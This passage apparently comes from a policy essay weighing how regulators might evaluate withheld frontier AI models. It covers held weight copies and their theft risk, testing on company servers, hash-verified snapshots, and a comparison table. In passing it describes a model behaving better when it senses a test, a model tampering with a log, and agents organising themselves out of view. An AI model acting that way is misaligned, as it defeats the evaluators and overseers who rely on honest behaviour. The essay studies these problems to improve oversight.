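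The UK AI Security Institute relies on consent, so it can ask about any model without having to prove that the model is on the market. But a company can refuse or offer very little time, as when the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute has still told the public more about a withheld model's behaviour than the Commission has, through its report on Mythos 5. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Commission has had its powers for only four months. But the institute had skilled testers and good relations with the companies before anyone needed them, and a law can't create those quickly. A legal right to inspect would be most useful to the institute as a fallback when a company refuses.

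### Keeping a copy of the weights

A regulator with its own copy of a model could test it without needing the company's cooperation each time. It could run as many tests as its budget allowed, examine the model's internals, and repeat an experiment after the company had moved on to another model. With a copy, investigators could have run new tests on the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The idea has some political support, as the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the US government demand a model's weights.

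Theft is the most obvious danger. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Each extra copy gives thieves another target. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of losing its weights, and a regulator with equally good security also holds them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.95^2 ≈ 9.8%.

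If American, European and British regulators each held a copy as well as the company, and each holder had a 5% risk, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 18.5%. A single regulator with a 1% risk would raise the total from the company's 5% to about 6%, which might be acceptable. These figures are invented, but they show that a regulator's security matters as much as its right to the copy.

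It isn't clear whether a government would protect a copy of a model better than a company would. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) describe RAND's security scale, which runs from level 1, enough to stop hobbyists, to level 5, secure against the world's most capable attackers. Google had described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with level 2. Delaney and Acharya think no private company can match the US government's experience of defending against foreign states, but they also note that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. A department that guards nuclear secrets would probably be more secure than most AI companies, but a new agency with a few dozen staff probably would not.

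The cost of computing depends mostly on the number of tests. A few racks of chips can run one copy of a very large model. Searching for rare failures is much more expensive. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and if each used 100,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, they would cost

3,000,000 × 100,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $3 million.

A government can afford that, though perhaps not every week, and long tasks done by groups of agents could cost many times more. Skilled people may be harder to find than money. The regulator would need engineers to keep an unfamiliar model running, security staff to guard it and researchers to design the tests, and AI companies compete for the same people.

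Unlike the FDA's trial data, the copy would also go out of date, because companies keep changing their internal models. Brundage and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The company could send a new copy every week, but each transfer would give thieves another chance to steal the model.

Even an up-to-date copy of an internal model would lack much of what makes the model dangerous. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes internal systems as parts of a changing network in which a model may call other models, edit the code they depend on and start training runs. A regulator with perfect copies of OpenAI's prototype could still have failed to discover that hundreds of agents would organise themselves through a shared software store, because it would not have had the store. The model might also recognise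 that it was being tested if it ran on an unfamiliar computer with no other agents and no real work, and behave better than usual.

Finally, a government could misuse its copy. Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, and an intelligence agency might be more interested in using that ability than in evaluating the model's safety. A law could ban every use except testing, keep the copy away from the police and the security services, and have a court review the records of use, but these limits would offer little protection if the government chose to ignore them. The concern that AI will concentrate power in a few companies also applies to giving a few officials the same models.

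### Testing on the company's machines

Most of these problems shrink if the regulator has a legal right to test the model where it already runs. Evaluators get the current version, with its tools and the other agents around it, and can mix tests in with its real work. The company pays for most of the equipment, and there is no additional copy for thieves to steal.

Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders with deep access could leak details of a model's design or safeguards, but think that temporary accounts, secure rooms and interfaces that never expose the weights can reduce this risk.

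The evaluators have to make sure they are testing the right model, since a dishonest company could give them a better-behaved version. It would help if the company recorded a cryptographic hash of each snapshot's weights in a register and inspectors recalculated it on the company's servers. A match would prove that they had the registered snapshot. They would still need to interview staff and read usage records to confirm that this was the snapshot people used.

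If logs let the company see the tests, it can train the model to pass them. The Commission can prevent this by switching off logging, but that also removes a record of what the evaluators did with a powerful model. A third party, perhaps a court, could keep the log and open it only if someone alleged misuse.

A copy held by the regulator is still better for settling disputes about past events. Suppose K interferes with a log, staff blame a software fault, and a whistleblower disagrees two years later. If the company has deleted its snapshot of K, nobody can rerun the episode. A law could require companies to keep important snapshots, along with the tools and instructions each one was given, and to send the regulator a sealed copy a year after internal use begins.

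By then, theft would usually do much less damage. Given the average lags measured in 2026, a year-old copy would often be weaker than an open-weight model the thief could download. This would not hold for a model that was an unusually large jump in capability, so the regulator should be able to leave that model with the company for longer.

### How the five arrangements compare

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence so far. Every row except the one on public sale describes a model that the company withholds. The scores for compelled access and held copies apply only if the law behind them covers that model. "Discovery" means finding problems nobody was looking for, and "independence" means independence from the company. A high score for security means a low risk of theft or misuse.

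| Arrangement | Discovery | Replication | Freedom to publish | Independence | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sale | High: many people bring tasks no tester would think of | Medium: anyone can repeat a test until the company changes or withdraws the model | High: nobody needs the company's approval | High: testers need only an account, though the company can close it | Low: users can misuse the model and rivals can copy its abilities |
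| Embedded evaluators | Medium: they see staff, records and early versions, but there are few of them | Low: hardly anyone else can see the same snapshot | Medium: they can publish conclusions, but the company can remove evidence | Low: the company can narrow or end the arrangement | High: a few vetted people work on company equipment |
| Registries | Low: they expose missing tests and changed plans, but few new faults | Low: outsiders can read the plan but cannot run the model | High: anyone can write about a public entry | Medium: the law sets the questions, but the company supplies the answers | High: entries contain no weights, though they may give rivals hints |
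| Compelled access | Medium: evaluators can see what employees see, but must know which model to ask about | Medium: they can return while the company keeps the snapshot | Low: officials' experts must keep secrets; a right like Article 40 would raise this to high | High: the company can't refuse or choose the testers | High: the weights stay where they are |
| Held copies | Medium: the regulator can run many tests, but without the model's usual tools and fellow agents | High: it can rerun the same snapshot for years | Low: officials decide what to release, as the FDA does | High: the company has no part in the tests | Low: thieves gain another target, and the government could misuse the model |
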